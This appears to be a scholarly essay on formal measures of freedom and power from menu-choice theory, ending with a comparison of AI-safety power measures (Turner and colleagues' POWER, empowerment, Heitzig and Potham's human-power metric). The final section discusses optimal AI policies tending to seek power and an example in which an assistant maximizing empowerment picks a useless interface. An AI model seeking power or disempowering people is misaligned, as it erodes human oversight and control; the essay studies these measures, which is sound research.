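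Someone also has to decide which preferences are reasonable. The reason for not using people's actual preferences is that people who lack options may stop wanting what they can't have, and a measure based on what they want could count this as a gain in freedom. The philosopher Annalisa Costella argues that switching to reasonable preferences is unnecessary and brings its own problems. People's all-things-considered preferences still contain information about whether having an option matters to their self-expression, and Costella thinks a measure of freedom can use this information.

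### Valuing attributes instead of options

Nehring and Clemens Puppe developed a more flexible approach that values menus by their attributes. We list the attributes that matter, give each one a value, and add up the values of those that at least one option on the menu has. Sher (2015) applies this approach to political freedom in *Evaluating Allocations of Freedom*.

Suppose being able to oppose the government is worth 1, being able to avoid punishment is worth 1, and being able to do both at once is worth a further 1. A menu with a protest that leads to punishment and a quiet walk that doesn't is worth 2, because it offers each attribute but never both together. A menu with only a protest without punishment is worth 3. Counting options would rank the first menu higher, because it has two options and the second has one. We can also deal with the buses by giving high values to travelling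 by train and travelling by bus, and almost none to the colour of the bus.

Mathematically, this is equivalent to a preference for flexibility. An attribute works like a taste that is satisfied by any option with that attribute. Conversely, we can split a taste that ranks a above b and b above c into two attributes, "being a" and "being either a or b". But Sher stresses that to set the weights for flexibility, we need to know what people are likely to want, whereas to set them for attributes, we need to judge how important it is to people's freedom that they can bring each one about.

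Sher gives the example of Ann, who is so loyal that she would never criticize the government. The freedom to criticize it has no flexibility value for her, yet it would seem wrong for the government to take that freedom away. Sher therefore combines two measures, one of how useful options are and one of how important it is to have access to them. If the overall measure has the same additive form and increases with both measures and nothing else, it must be a weighted average of the two.

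For instance, if permission to criticize the government is worth 0 for usefulness and 1 for importance, equal weights make it worth 0.5. We can describe the combined measure as the preference for flexibility of someone who sometimes wants to criticize the government, but Ann isn't such a person, and no such person has to exist. So someone can use an additive formula to compare freedom, and defend every weight in it, without any view about how likely people are to have each goal.

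Suppes later took almost the opposite approach in *The Nature and Measurement of Freedom* (1996), and proposed measuring freedom by the entropy of a person's choices. This is −Σ p log p, summed over the options, where p is the probability that the person chooses a given option. When all the options are equally likely, entropy ranks menus by number of options. Otherwise it depends on what the person tends to choose. Someone who takes the train and the bus equally often has an entropy of 1 bit. If the town introduces free taxis, and they now take one 90% of the time and the train and bus 5% each, their entropy falls to about 0.57 bits. The measure therefore violates monotonicity. It measures how unpredictable a person's choices are, which can fall when they gain an option they really like.

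### Freedom as control

Sher (2020) treats freedom as control over outcomes and adds a neutrality axiom to Dekel and colleagues' axioms for menus of lotteries. The resulting ranking of menus is that of a judge who values flexibility but doesn't favour any outcome in advance.

When steak and chicken are the only outcomes, a neutral judge ranks steak alone equal to chicken alone, so the weights a and b in the formula a·h + b·(1 − l) must be equal. The value of the menu [l, h] is then a·(1 + h − l), which depends only on the interval's width, h − l. This width is how much the person can change the probability of steak. Under the unanimity ranking, [0, 0.5] and [0.25, 0.75] were not comparable, but every neutral judge ranks them equal because both have a width of 0.5.

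We can apply this to voting with an example from the World Economic Forum's *Why economists need to think about freedom* (2018). Ann, Bob and Carol must choose between Clinton and Trump, and they can't all control the outcome. Suppose Ann thinks Bob and Carol are each equally likely to vote either way. Under majority rule, Ann decides the election if they split, which happens half the time. Clinton's chance of winning is 75% if Ann votes for her and 25% if Ann votes for Trump, so Ann's menu has a width of 0.5. If Ann decided the election alone, her menu would have a width of 1, and Bob's and Carol's would each have a width of 0.

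Banzhaf power, a standard measure of voting power, is the probability that a vote is decisive when all the other votes are equally likely to go either way. Sher shows that it coincides with the consensus of neutral judges about voting.

With three or more outcomes, neutral judges can disagree. A judge who has easily satisfied tastes in mind will rank Tarsney's veto position above the boost position, and one who has demanding tastes in mind will do the reverse. Sher looks for the comparisons on which all neutral judges agree. *Freedom as Control* (Sher 2014), an earlier version, describes the resulting ranking as incomplete and as a middle path between measures that use preferences and measures that don't.

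Neutrality is itself a choice of weights, and it suits some questions better than others. Suppose one surgeon can raise a patient's chance of survival from 50% to 100%, and another can only lower it from 50% to 0%. A neutral judge would say they have equal control. That is a fair description of how much difference each can make, but we would need to drop neutrality to say that the first surgeon is better able to do what surgeons usually want.

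### What people count

Ferreira and colleagues tested how people compare menus. In March 2021, they surveyed 4,902 people in ten countries, including Brazil, China, France, Japan, Turkey and the United States. Participants read about two identical patients who each needed a minor operation and could choose from the hospitals in their insurance plans. Each hospital had ratings for staff (excluding doctors) and comfort. In 15 comparisons of plans with one to three hospitals, participants said which patient had more freedom of choice, which hospital was best, and which plan was better overall.

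| Larger menu compared with the smaller one | Said the larger menu gave more freedom | Said the larger menu was the better plan |
|---|---|---|
| Adds a hospital very similar to the two already there | 72.9% | 52.2% |
| Adds a clearly different hospital of similar quality | 75.3% | 59.5% |
| Adds a very bad hospital (staff 20%, comfort 30%) | 55.2% | 24.6% |
| Has three mediocre hospitals instead of one good one | 68.5% | 15.9% |

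Most participants judged freedom by the number of hospitals available, even when the added hospital was very bad. Similarity between hospitals also made little difference, although two hospitals with almost the same ratings are still different places, unlike two buses that differ only in colour. Participants agreed less about the first axiom. When one patient could use only a hospital rated 80% on both scales and the other only a hospital rated 60%, 55% of participants said both patients had the same freedom, while 42.2% said the patient with the better hospital had more.

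Ferreira and colleagues also matched each participant to whichever of 23 rules best fitted their answers, allowing for mistakes. On the question about freedom, 68% fitted a rule based mainly on the number of options, including 38% who fitted a simple count, and 3% fitted rules based on reasonable preferences. The share fitting number-based rules ranged from 57% in Japan and China to 81% in Portugal, after adjusting for differences between the samples. On the question about the better plan, 16% fitted number-based rules and 37% fitted rules based mainly on the best hospital.

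The survey also shows that many people value having more options for its own sake. Ferreira and colleagues looked at cases where a participant thought that one menu gave more freedom but that its best hospital was no better than the other's. In 48% of these cases, the participant still called the freer menu the better plan, and 85% of the participants who faced such a case did so at least once. Among participants who ever thought the freer menu's best hospital was worse, about a third still preferred that menu at least once.

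A desire for flexibility can't easily explain these answers when the extra hospital is worse than another on both ratings. Some participants may have assumed that a patient with more hospitals would live closer to one, but Ferreira and colleagues doubt that anyone would choose the very bad hospital for that reason. The order of the questions had some effect, with 42% fitting a simple count when the question about freedom came first and 34% when the question about the best hospital did. The question about the better plan always came last, so the earlier ones may have made people think more about freedom. Participants were also judging hypothetical plans for other people and had nothing at stake themselves.

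The results are good evidence that many people judge freedom of choice by the number of options, but they probably don't do so by giving equal weight to goals. To reproduce their count with single-option goals, a patient who wants only the very bad hospital would have to count as much as any other. Most participants who thought this hospital added freedom probably had no such patient in mind, since fewer than half as many people thought it made the plan better. A hospital that nobody would choose adds nothing to general power, even if it adds to freedom of choice.

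## What the representation says about the person who ranks

A person whose ranking satisfies the menu axioms may not be weighing goals at all. The theorems represent the ranking with a formula that includes tastes, but the person may have been thinking about something else, such as the number of hospitals.

Economists usually say that a person who satisfies Savage's axioms behaves as if they had subjective probabilities, and don't ask whether the person really reasons that way. Dekel and colleagues found this question harder to set aside for menus, but they "remain agnostic" about whether the person foresees the tastes in the formula. The formula may literally describe how the person thinks, or it may be only an *as-if representation*, which reproduces a ranking whether or not the person used it to rank.

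### Unforeseen contingencies

The question arose because Kreps (1992), in *Static Choice in the Presence of Unforeseen Contingencies*, reinterpreted the formula as a model of people who know they haven't thought of everything.

In their 1998 survey, Dekel and colleagues illustrate the problem with a person who can buy an umbrella, save their money or invest it in Haiti. This person has considered whether it will rain but has never thought about a revolution in Haiti, which would turn a gain of 10 on the investment into a loss of 100. Never having thought of a revolution differs from giving it zero probability. Hearing that there might or might not be a revolution could change this person's decision, but it would tell them nothing if they had already considered one and ruled it out.

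In Savage's theory, people need a complete list of the possible states of the world, and the investor doesn't have one. But they may suspect that their list is incomplete. Kreps proposed that we could detect this by asking the person "how much flexibility he wishes to preserve in the future". Suppose the investor could sign a contract today that fixes what they will do if it rains and what they will do if it stays dry. If they thought that only rain mattered, they would lose nothing by signing. If they suspected that there was more to learn, they would prefer a contract that left several actions open in each case. Kreps's formula for the value of a contract f is

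V(f) = Σ Σ max U(b, t, s),

where the first sum runs over the foreseen states s, the second over tastes t, and the maximum over the actions b that the contract leaves open in state s.

On this reading, a taste can represent a change in circumstances while what the person wants stays the same. The investor always wants more money. A taste that ranks the Haitian investment last represents a revolution, or anything else that would make the investment fail.

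But if the investor really has a list of all the ways each action could turn out, it isn't clear that they have failed to foresee anything important. Dekel and colleagues point out that this matters for contract theory. Eric Maskin and Jean Tirole showed that it does no harm if the parties to a contract can't describe future events, as long as they all know which payoffs are possible. Their solution doesn't seem to work for people who only behave as if they had a list of payoffs.

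A person who distrusts their own list may also be more cautious than the additive formula allows. The 1998 survey suggests they might value a menu by the taste it serves worst, which would show a stronger aversion to what they haven't foreseen.

### A kitchen that runs out of dishes

People can also want flexibility when they know exactly what they like. Barberà and Grodal (2002), in *Preference for Flexibility and the Opportunities of Choice*, study someone with one fixed utility function who worries that some options will disappear before they choose. If P(T) is the probability that exactly the options in T remain, a menu A is worth

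V(A) = Σ P(T)·max u(b),

where the sum runs over the sets T and the maximum over the options b that are in both A and T. Barberà and Grodal prove that this formula can explain any complete ranking in which a menu always ranks above the smaller menus it contains. They describe the result as essentially the same as Kreps's, with a different interpretation.

We can see why by returning to Kreps's proof, which also covers rankings where an added option sometimes gains nothing. Each taste in the proof was a taste for anything outside some set s. Instead of this taste, imagine an evening when the kitchen has run out of everything in s, and a diner who likes all the dishes equally but doesn't want to go hungry. We can then turn the weights in the proof into probabilities by dropping their minus signs and dividing by their total. For steak, chicken and soup, the weights were −1, −1, −1, −3, −1 and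 −3, so we divide by 10:

| What the kitchen still has | Probability |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 10% |
| Chicken | 10% |
| Chicken and soup | 10% |
| Steak | 30% |
| Steak and chicken | 10% |
| Steak and soup | 30% |

Here are the values of the seven menus for this diner and for the original diner, who will want steak nine evenings in ten.

| Menu | Value to the diner with two possible tastes | Chance that something on the menu is left |
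|---|---|---|
| Steak, chicken, soup | 1 | 90% |
| Steak, chicken | 1 | 90% |
| Steak, soup | 0.95 | 80% |
| Steak | 0.9 | 70% |
| Chicken, soup | 0.55 | 60% |
| Soup | 0.5 | 40% |
| Chicken | 0.1 | 30% |

Both diners rank the menus in the same order. Adding soup to steak and chicken does not help the second diner either, because whenever the kitchen still has soup, it also has steak or chicken. The translation works for every ranking of finite menus that satisfies Kreps's two axioms, so nobody can prove from such a ranking that the person who made it is unsure what they will want.

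We could tell the two diners apart by offering to reserve a portion of every dish on the menu. The diner who fears the kitchen will run out would pay for this, and the one who trusts the kitchen wouldn't. But then we have to ask about reservations as well as menus.

Barberà and Grodal also show that we can't learn anything about the fixed utilities unless we restrict the probabilities. Suppose options a, b and c are worth 3, 2 and 1 to someone, having nothing is worth 0, and exactly one option will survive. If the probabilities of survival are 2/11 for a, 3/11 for b and 6/11 for c, each option adds 6/11 to the expected utility of any menu. This person ranks menus purely by the number of options, even though they like a much more than c.

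The natural restriction is that options survive independently of each other, and Barberà and Grodal find that this excludes many rankings. It excludes the one in the table. If dishes ran out independently, soup would sometimes be the only dish left, so it would add something to a menu of steak and chicken. (We could avoid this by making some dish certain to be there or certain to be gone, but then other parts of the ranking wouldn't fit.)

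Under independence, we can also learn about utilities. In the ranking by length, single options tie, so each option's probability of survival times its utility must equal the same number k. A pair is then worth k(2 − p), where p is the probability that the better of the two survives. For all three pairs to tie, the best and second-best options must be equally likely to survive, and therefore equally good. So under independence, someone with the strict preferences 3, 2 and 1 couldn't rank menus by length.

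### News before the choice

We also keep options open because we expect to learn something before we choose. *A Theory of Subjective Learning* (Dillenberger, Lleras and colleagues, 2014) models this with menus of *acts*, options whose payoffs depend on a state of the world that nobody knows yet.

In a version of their example, one bet pays 1 if it rains and 0 if it doesn't, another pays the reverse, and a safe option pays 0.75 either way. Suppose there is a 50% chance of rain and a 50% chance of hearing a perfectly reliable forecast before choosing. With all three options available, a person gets 1 if they hear the forecast and 0.75 if they don't, or 0.875 on average. With only the two bets they average 0.75, the same as with the safe option alone. They want to keep the safe option alongside the bets because they don't know whether they will hear the forecast.

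In general, Dillenberger and colleagues value a menu F by

V(F) = Σ p(π)·max Σ π(s)·f(s),

where the first sum runs over the beliefs π that the person might hold after the news, the maximum over the acts f in F, and the inner sum over the states s. (The paper uses an integral to allow for infinitely many beliefs.) The formula has the same form as the one for tastes, with beliefs in their place. A person who has just learned that it will rain prefers the bet on rain, much as a diner who wants steak prefers steak.

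Unlike the weights on tastes, these weights are probabilities, and the ranking determines them uniquely. Rescaling the utilities can no longer offset a change in the probabilities, because the safe option is worth 3/4 whatever the person comes to believe. This assumes that a given payoff matters equally in every state.

Dillenberger and colleagues suggest that a regulator could use the idea to detect insider trading. Suppose a company offers an employee shares, either with or without the right to sell them early at the market price. An employee who will learn only what the public learns should be indifferent to this right, at least if no surprise public news is likely. An employee who would give up pay for it probably expects to receive private information. Uncertainty about future tastes wouldn't explain the choice, because people expect to still like money next year.

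So two people may both value flexibility highly, one because they have many possible tastes and the other because they expect to be well informed. When the options are bets on the weather or shares in a company, we can be fairly confident that the explanation is information. When the options are dishes or careers, a person might want flexibility because they expect their tastes to change, because they expect to learn more about the options, or both.

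Other motives can also make the evidence about information less clear. In *Scrutiny and Conservatism*, Cheung and Wang (2026) study people who expect others to judge their choices with hindsight. In their example, a patient is equally likely to be either of two types, and a physician chooses a treatment after a test that raises the probability of one type or the other to 60%.

| Treatment | Benefit to a type 1 patient | Benefit to a type 2 patient |
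|---|---|---|
| Established | 10 | 1 |
| Standard | 5 | 6 |
| Experimental | 14 | −2.5 |

Adding the experimental treatment to the other two raises the average benefit from 6 to 6.5, because the physician can use it when the test points to type 1. But it also raises the average benefit that a physician with perfect hindsight would have achieved, from 8 to 10, so the average shortfall grows from 2 to 3.5. A physician who counts the blame for each unit of shortfall as a loss of K units of benefit would rather not have the experimental treatment available when K is above 1/3.

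Cheung and Wang prove that a ranking of menus determines only a minimum for how much a person expects to learn and a minimum for how much they fear blame. People with better information and more fear can produce the same ranking. In the bets on rain, for example, suppose one person will hear no forecast and doesn't fear blame, so the menu with all three options is worth 0.75 to them. Another has an even chance of a perfect forecast but loses 1 for every unit of shortfall. With the forecast, the second person gets 1 and no blame. Without it, they take the safe option and lose 0.25 of its 0.75, because the right bet would have paid 1, leaving 0.5. On average the menu is worth (1 + 0.5)/2 = 0.75 to them as well.

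The fear of blame cancels the value of the forecast for every other menu too, so these two people always rank menus the same way. Their later choices would reveal the difference, since the first would always take the safe option from this menu and the second would take a bet half the time.

### Representation and reality

Philosophers disagree about whether representation theorems can ever show what people think. Meacham and Weisberg (2011), in *Representation Theorems and the Foundations of Decision Theory*, argue that they can't. We can represent a bank machine as a tireless human teller, but that doesn't make it one. In another example, Sherlock Holmes is hit on the head and acquires the beliefs and desires of his enemy, Moriarty, while his preferences between actions stay the same. The theorem takes only preferences as input, so it still assigns Holmes his old beliefs and desires. The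 case is bizarre, but it shows that we need a further assumption to infer what a person thinks from the representation.

Meacham and Weisberg argue that there is no good version of this assumption. As a claim about how people actually think, it conflicts with evidence that people often fail to maximize expected utility. Many of us would drive across town to pay $40 for groceries instead of $50, but not to save the same $10 on a computer that costs $2,295. If we instead define a person's beliefs as whatever probabilities the theorem produces, the assumption is true but may have nothing to do with beliefs in the ordinary sense. They also reject the fallback claim that people who satisfy the axioms ought to act as if they had such probabilities, because it only repeats that their preferences should satisfy the axioms, which we assumed at the start.

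The philosopher Lyle Zynda had already argued in 2000 that preferences that fit expected utility perfectly also fit formulas without probabilities. Zynda's example applies to the diner who will want steak with probability 0.9 and chicken with probability 0.1. Multiplying each probability by 9 and adding 1 gives 9.1 and 1.9, which aren't probabilities because they add up to 11. But if we subtract 1 from each before multiplying by the utilities, every menu is worth nine times what it was, so the ranking stays the same.

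Are these different beliefs, or the same beliefs on a different scale? *Realism and Representations in Decision Theory* compares the question to measuring length. We normally add the lengths of two rods laid end to end, but we could use a scale on which we multiply them, as long as we rewrote the laws of physics to match. The rods would be the same. By this reasoning, a diner with beliefs of 9.1 and 1.9 has the same beliefs as one with 0.9 and 0.1, because we changed the formula along with the numbers.

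The paper argues that some other representations describe different minds even though they fit the same preferences. Ana, Ben and Cleo, for example, ranked all menus alike. But getting the right prize is worth 3 to Ana under either taste, while for Ben it is worth 4 under one and 2 under the other. No change of scale can turn Ana's 3 into both 4 and 2. If beliefs exist apart from preferences and help to cause them, Ana and Ben think differently. Someone who thinks that probabilities only describe preferences can deny this, but then saying that Ana has a goal distribution only redescribes her ranking.

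We might still argue that the simplest formula is probably the true one, as scientists often do with theories about things they can't observe. This argument is persuasive when the formula also predicts something new, such as the link between paying for an option and using it in Dean and McNeill's experiment. But it is hard to tell from the ranking alone which formula is simplest. Explaining the ranking by two possible tastes requires no assumptions about the kitchen, while explaining it by the diner's fear of an empty kitchen requires only one taste. Meacham and Weisberg add that a simple theory deserves credit as an approximation only if no equally simple rival does better, and they think psychologists have found better rivals to expected utility.

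### Ranking positions for someone else

Suppose an analyst ranks government offices by how much power they confer, has no doubts about their own tastes, and will never hold any of the offices. If the ranking has an additive formula, the tastes in that formula can't be guesses about what the analyst will want later.

The tastes may reflect the analyst's uncertainty about which actions will work, rather than different goals. Suppose the analyst assumes that every office-holder wants only to cut emissions. One office can impose a carbon tax, another can regulate power stations, and a third can do either. Courts may strike down either measure, and the analyst thinks the tax would survive with probability 0.7 and the regulation with probability 0.6, independently. At least one would survive with probability 0.88, so the analyst ranks the third office highest.

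An additive formula with three tastes reproduces this ranking. Only the tax satisfies the first taste, which has weight 0.28. Only the regulation satisfies the second, with weight 0.18, and either policy satisfies the third, with weight 0.42. The weights are the probabilities that only the tax survives, that only the regulation survives, and that both survive. If we mistook them for a distribution over goals, we would conclude that the analyst expects some politicians to want a carbon tax for its own sake.

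We can avoid this mistake by describing the offices more fully, as Tarsney does, with a lottery over final outcomes for each complete plan. In the third office, the complete plan "Impose the tax, and regulate if the courts strike it down" has an 88% chance of cutting emissions. The best plans in the other two offices have 70% and 60% chances, so a single goal now explains the ranking. We can include news by letting plans depend on what the office-holder learns.

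This makes it easier to infer goals from a ranking. Once the plans cover everything that might happen, the best plan for any one goal in a merged menu was already in one of the two original menus. If the analyst still ranks the merged menu above both originals, the reason can't be the courts or any expected news. It could still be unforeseen contingencies, since nobody can plan for an event they haven't thought of. An analyst who suspects that their list of events is incomplete may consider an office with more varied plans more powerful, even if they have only one goal in mind.

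Even if the analyst has no such suspicion and the weights really do fall on goals, the weights could express how important the analyst thinks it is to be able to achieve each goal, as in the measures of freedom, instead of how likely anyone is to have it. Nor does it follow that if the analyst ought to satisfy the axioms, they ought to have probabilities for goals. Meacham and Weisberg's objection applies here too, because satisfying the axioms only requires a ranking that weighing goals could produce, and the analyst may have arrived at that ranking some other way.

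We could find out what the weights mean to an analyst by seeing how the analyst's ranking responds to evidence. Suppose a survey shows that far more politicians want to change the tax law than anyone had thought. An analyst whose weights are forecasts of what office-holders will want should now rank offices with control over taxes higher, while one whose weights are judgments of importance could leave the ranking as it was. Both could have started with the same ranking, and so the same formula, and neither would be incoherent.

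## Power measures from AI research compared with the theorems

AI researchers want to measure power to tell whether an AI system is gaining it and whether people are losing it. Most of their measures give each situation a number and therefore rank every pair of situations, so we can check which menu axioms they satisfy.

### An average over reward functions

In *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power*, Alexander Turner and colleagues study an agent that moves between finitely many states. At each step the agent picks an action, which determines the probabilities of the next state. Its goal is a *reward function*, which sets the number of points it gets per step in each state. Each step of delay multiplies the value of points by a discount rate γ between 0 and 1. The *optimal value* of a state is the highest discounted total the agent can expect when starting there.

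Turner and colleagues draw the reward function from a probability distribution and average the optimal values. They leave out the points for the starting state, because the agent has no control over being there. They also rescale the total so that it doesn't grow without limit as γ approaches 1. The result is

POWER(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × E[V(s) − R(s)],

where V(s) is the optimal value of state s under the reward function R, R(s) is the reward for s itself, and E is the average over reward functions.

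Suppose the rewards of different states are independent and uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, and γ is 1/2. These are three of the paper's examples, retold as rooms:

| Where the agent is | What it can do | POWER |
|---|---|---|
| A dead end | Stay | 0.50 |
| A room with a neighbouring room that it can enter but must leave at once | Stay, or alternate between the two | 0.61 |
| A room with a neighbouring room where it can remain | Stay in either, or alternate | 0.67 |

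In the dead end, the agent gets one random reward, which averages 1/2. If it can remain in either of two rooms, it gets the larger of two random rewards, which averages 2/3.

### Visits as lotteries

A plan for moving between states determines how often the agent visits each one. If we discount visits by a factor of γ per time step, the visits under any plan add up to 1/(1 − γ). Leaving out the starting visit reduces the total to γ/(1 − γ), and multiplying by (1 − γ)/γ rescales it to 1. So each plan assigns the states non-negative weights that add up to 1, which makes it a lottery over states.

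We can picture the lottery as a process that stops with probability 1 − γ after each step, and the prize is the agent's location when the process stops. The agent that must leave the neighbouring room at once has a 2/3 chance of ending in that room and a 1/3 chance of ending in the original one if it alternates between them.

If A is the set of lotteries available from state s, the formula for POWER becomes

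POWER(s) = E[max Σ β(b)·R(b)],

where the sum runs over the states b and the maximum over the lotteries β in A. For each reward function, the maximum is the highest expected utility available in the menu A. POWER is therefore an additive representation, with reward functions as tastes, and its ranking of menus satisfies monotonicity and independence.

The definition of POWER includes an explicit distribution over goals, but we can't recover that distribution from the ranking of menus, because we could make a goal more likely and scale down its rewards to match without changing the ranking.

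The lotteries record how often the agent visits each state but not in what order. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) gives the example of someone who wants to eat an apple after finishing their coffee. We can express this goal in terms of states only if each state records what happened before it.

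### Why a rival to POWER must break an axiom

Suppose a researcher distrusts every proposed distribution of reward functions and invents a measure of power defined without reference to goals. The measure depends only on which lotteries are available, and it has to work in any environment. It must then rank all finite menus of lotteries, because we can build an environment for each menu by giving the agent one action for each lottery and letting it stay forever in whichever state it reaches.

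If the new measure satisfies the axioms, the converse direction of Dekel and colleagues' additive theorem gives a positive weight for each taste. Dividing the weights by their total gives a distribution over reward functions. POWER with this distribution ranks every menu exactly as the new measure does, so the researcher has only found another version of POWER.

The choice of distribution can change the ranking completely. If we are certain that the agent wants to be switched off, being off has the highest POWER of any state. Turner and colleagues deal with this by counting how many permuted versions of a distribution give one state more POWER than another. Suppose an agent that is off must stay off, while an agent in either of two rooms can remain there or move to the other. If the goal is to be off, being off has more POWER than being in a room. Swapping "off" with one room or the other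 gives two more goals, and being in a room has more POWER for both, so the count favors the rooms two to one.

More generally, if an agent can do everything from one state that it can do from another, after we relabel the states, the first state never loses such a vote. The vote gives every permutation the same weight, although Turner and colleagues acknowledge that some may be more likely in practice. It also leaves many pairs of states unranked, as we would expect from Tarsney's proof that no complete ranking predicts choices under every symmetric distribution of goals.

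Even with a fixed distribution, an agent may be more likely to choose the state with less POWER. In one of their examples, two neighbouring states have POWER 3/4 and 2/3, but moving to the second is optimal with probability 2/3. They explain that POWER depends on the mean optimal value, whereas the probability of being chosen is more like a median.

### Environments with few menus

We can uniquely identify the tastes in an additive formula only if we know how the measure ranks all menus of lotteries, but a single environment with ten states offers at most ten menus.

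Suppose a robot at a fork can go to a dock or a workshop and must then stay there. The menus in this environment are both places, the dock alone, and the workshop alone. If someone ranks them in that order, the dock could have any share of the total weight between 50% and 100%.

More states would narrow the range. Suppose that from one new state the robot can choose any chance of reaching the dock from 0% to 90%, and from another any chance from 40% to 100%. Someone who ranks the second state higher must give the dock more than 80% of the weight, because that state is worth 0.1 more to a robot that wants the dock and 0.4 less to one that wants the workshop. Each comparison only adds an inequality, so finitely many comparisons usually leave a range of weights.

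With more than two final outcomes, we may not be able to identify the goals either. Payró's result on finite lists of choices implies that if a distribution over reward functions produces a strict ranking of ten states, some distribution over only nine reward functions produces the same ranking.

*On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) includes a theorem that optimal values encode the structure of a deterministic environment. If we knew the optimal value of each state under every reward function, we could work out which states lead to which. But POWER averages over the reward functions, and we can't recover the individual values from the averages for a few states.

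### Empowerment

Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2005) proposed empowerment, a measure that contains no reward function. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013) begin their introduction to the measure by asking whether it is better to own a corkscrew than not. Most people would say yes even if they had no particular bottle to open, because they like to be prepared. Empowerment is meant to capture this preparedness in a "task-independent" way.

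Imagine an observer who sees the outcome of an agent's action but not the action itself. The mutual information between the two measures, in bits, how much the outcome tells the observer about the action. It depends on how often the agent takes each action, and empowerment is the highest value it can reach. Engineers call this maximum the *channel capacity*. If action i leads to lottery βᵢ and the agent takes it with probability pᵢ, then

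empowerment = max [H(Σ pᵢβᵢ) − Σ pᵢH(βᵢ)],

where H is entropy and the maximum runs over the probabilities pᵢ. The first term is the observer's uncertainty about the outcome before learning the action, and the second is the average uncertainty that remains afterwards.

Without noise, each action has only one possible outcome, so the second term is zero. The first term is largest when all reachable outcomes are equally likely, and then equals the base-2 logarithm of their number. Empowerment therefore ranks noiseless menus by their number of outcomes. Like any ranking that counts options, this one has an additive formula with one equally weighted goal for each outcome. In the robot's environment, the fork has an empowerment of 1 bit and the dock and workshop have 0. POWER gives the same order if both goals have equal weight, so we can't tell the two measures apart by their rankings in this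 environment.

The original definition of empowerment considers the state after a fixed number of steps and assumes the agent chooses all its actions in advance. *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* objects that the resulting value can depend on whether the number of steps is odd or even. *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment* (2025) prefers a version in which the agent can respond to what it observes, which is closer to the complete plans we have been using to describe positions.

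### What noise reveals

Suppose an agent will get either steak or chicken and can choose any probability of steak within an interval. The empowerment of [0, 0.5] is log₂(5/4), or about 0.322 bits, and that of [0.25, 0.75] is about 0.189 bits. The first is higher because an observer who sees steak knows that the agent didn't choose a zero chance of it, whereas with [0.25, 0.75] either prize could have come from either end of the interval.

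Ranking menus by empowerment breaks independence. A menu with only one lottery has an empowerment of 0 because the agent has nothing to choose, so certain chicken ties with an even chance of steak or chicken. If we mix each of these menus half and half with the menu of both dishes, the available probabilities of steak are [0, 0.5] and [0.25, 0.75]. Independence and continuity imply that the mixtures tie too, but their empowerment differs.

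The additive formula for two prizes leads to the same conflict. If all one-lottery menus tie, the formula's two weights must be equal. Sher's neutral judges also weight the two tastes equally, and they rank these two intervals equal. So no weights on the two tastes can reproduce the ranking by empowerment.

Empowerment is nevertheless complete, transitive, continuous and monotone. Adding an option can't lower it, since the agent can choose the new option with probability zero. Adding random choices between existing options doesn't change it. These properties are enough for the weak representation, so we can still calculate empowerment from the best expected utility that a menu offers under each taste.

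With three prizes, empowerment also violates ordinal submodularity. An example starts with a menu of two lotteries. One gives steak or soup with equal probability, and the other gives chicken or soup with equal probability. We then add a third lottery that gives soup with probability 3/4, steak with probability 1/8 and chicken with probability 1/8.

| Menu | Empowerment in bits | With the soupy lottery added |
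|---|---|---|
| The two original lotteries | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| The two original lotteries, certain steak and certain chicken | 1.170 | 1.248 |

Adding the soupy lottery to the smaller menu doesn't increase empowerment, because choosing it would make the agent's actions harder to infer from the outcomes, although someone who wants soup would gain from having it. Adding it to the larger menu does increase empowerment, because soup is otherwise rare there and therefore more informative. By the easy direction of Kreps's theorem, no sum of best utilities can produce this pattern, even if tastes don't obey expected utility. Empowerment therefore has tastes and an aggregator, but it doesn't average over any distribution of goals.

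### Switches that nobody needs

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues construct a case where empowerment gives a bad ranking because it assumes so little about goals. In their example, a person has four possible goals and three steps to act, and an AI assistant can choose between two interfaces.

- Switchboard: at each step the person can flip one of seven switches or do nothing. The switches have no bearing on any goal, and the person can't attain any of the four.
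- Helper: the switches don't work, but the person can attain whichever goal they like, at any of the three steps.

The switchboard allows 8 × 8 × 8 = 512 histories, so its empowerment is 9 bits. The helper allows only 13 histories, because the person can attain one of four goals at one of three steps or attain none. Its empowerment is log₂ 13, or about 3.7 bits. An assistant that maximized the person's empowerment would choose the switchboard.

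There is no noise here, so we could get the same ranking by giving equal weight to a separate goal for each history. Anyone who prefers the helper rejects those weights, just as someone who ignores the colour of a bus rejects a simple count of options.

Researchers can avoid the problem by measuring only some features of the outcome. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) does this with a "sensor" that selects the parts of the future state the agent wants to control. If the sensor registered only which goal the person attained by the end, the switchboard would have an empowerment of 0 and the helper log₂ 5, or about 2.3 bits. But whoever chooses the sensor decides which differences matter.

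### An effective number of goals

Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, make the goals explicit. They want AI systems to preserve and increase human power without having to guess what any person actually wants. For each possible goal g, they estimate the probability C(g) that the person would attain it if they tried. The person's power is then

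log₂ Σ C(g)^ζ,

where the sum runs over the possible goals and ζ (zeta) is a parameter. Someone who can attain any one of k goals for certain has a power of log₂ k, so we can read the sum as an effective number of goals.

If ζ is 1 and the person always chooses the best option for their goal, the sum is additive in the sense of the menu-choice theorems, with equal weight on every goal. But Heitzig and Potham set ζ above 1, because they think a choice between two certain outcomes gives a person more power than a choice between two coin tosses. If the two tosses have four different possible outcomes in total and ζ is 2, the choice between certain outcomes scores 2 and the choice between tosses scores 4 × (1/2)² = 1.

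This preference for reliability also breaks independence. Suppose one menu offers outcomes a and b and another offers c and d, both scoring 2. If we mix them half and half, the person can get each of the four outcomes with probability at most 1/2, so the mixture scores 1. Under independence, the mixture should tie with the original menus.

*A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, a later paper by Heitzig and Potham, derives the formula from axioms, one of which they also call independence. Under this axiom, a goal that a person is equally able to attain in two situations doesn't affect which situation ranks higher. This makes power depend on a sum over goals but doesn't make the sum proportional to the chances of success, and an additive representation for menus of lotteries requires both.

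Here are the two intervals again under each measure, with steak and chicken as the only goals:

| Measure | [0, 0.5] | [0.25, 0.75] |
|---|---|---|
| POWER with equal weights | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Heitzig and Potham's measure, ζ = 1 | 0.585 | 0.585 |
| Heitzig and Potham's measure, ζ = 2 | 0.322 | 0.170 |
| Empowerment | 0.322 | 0.189 |

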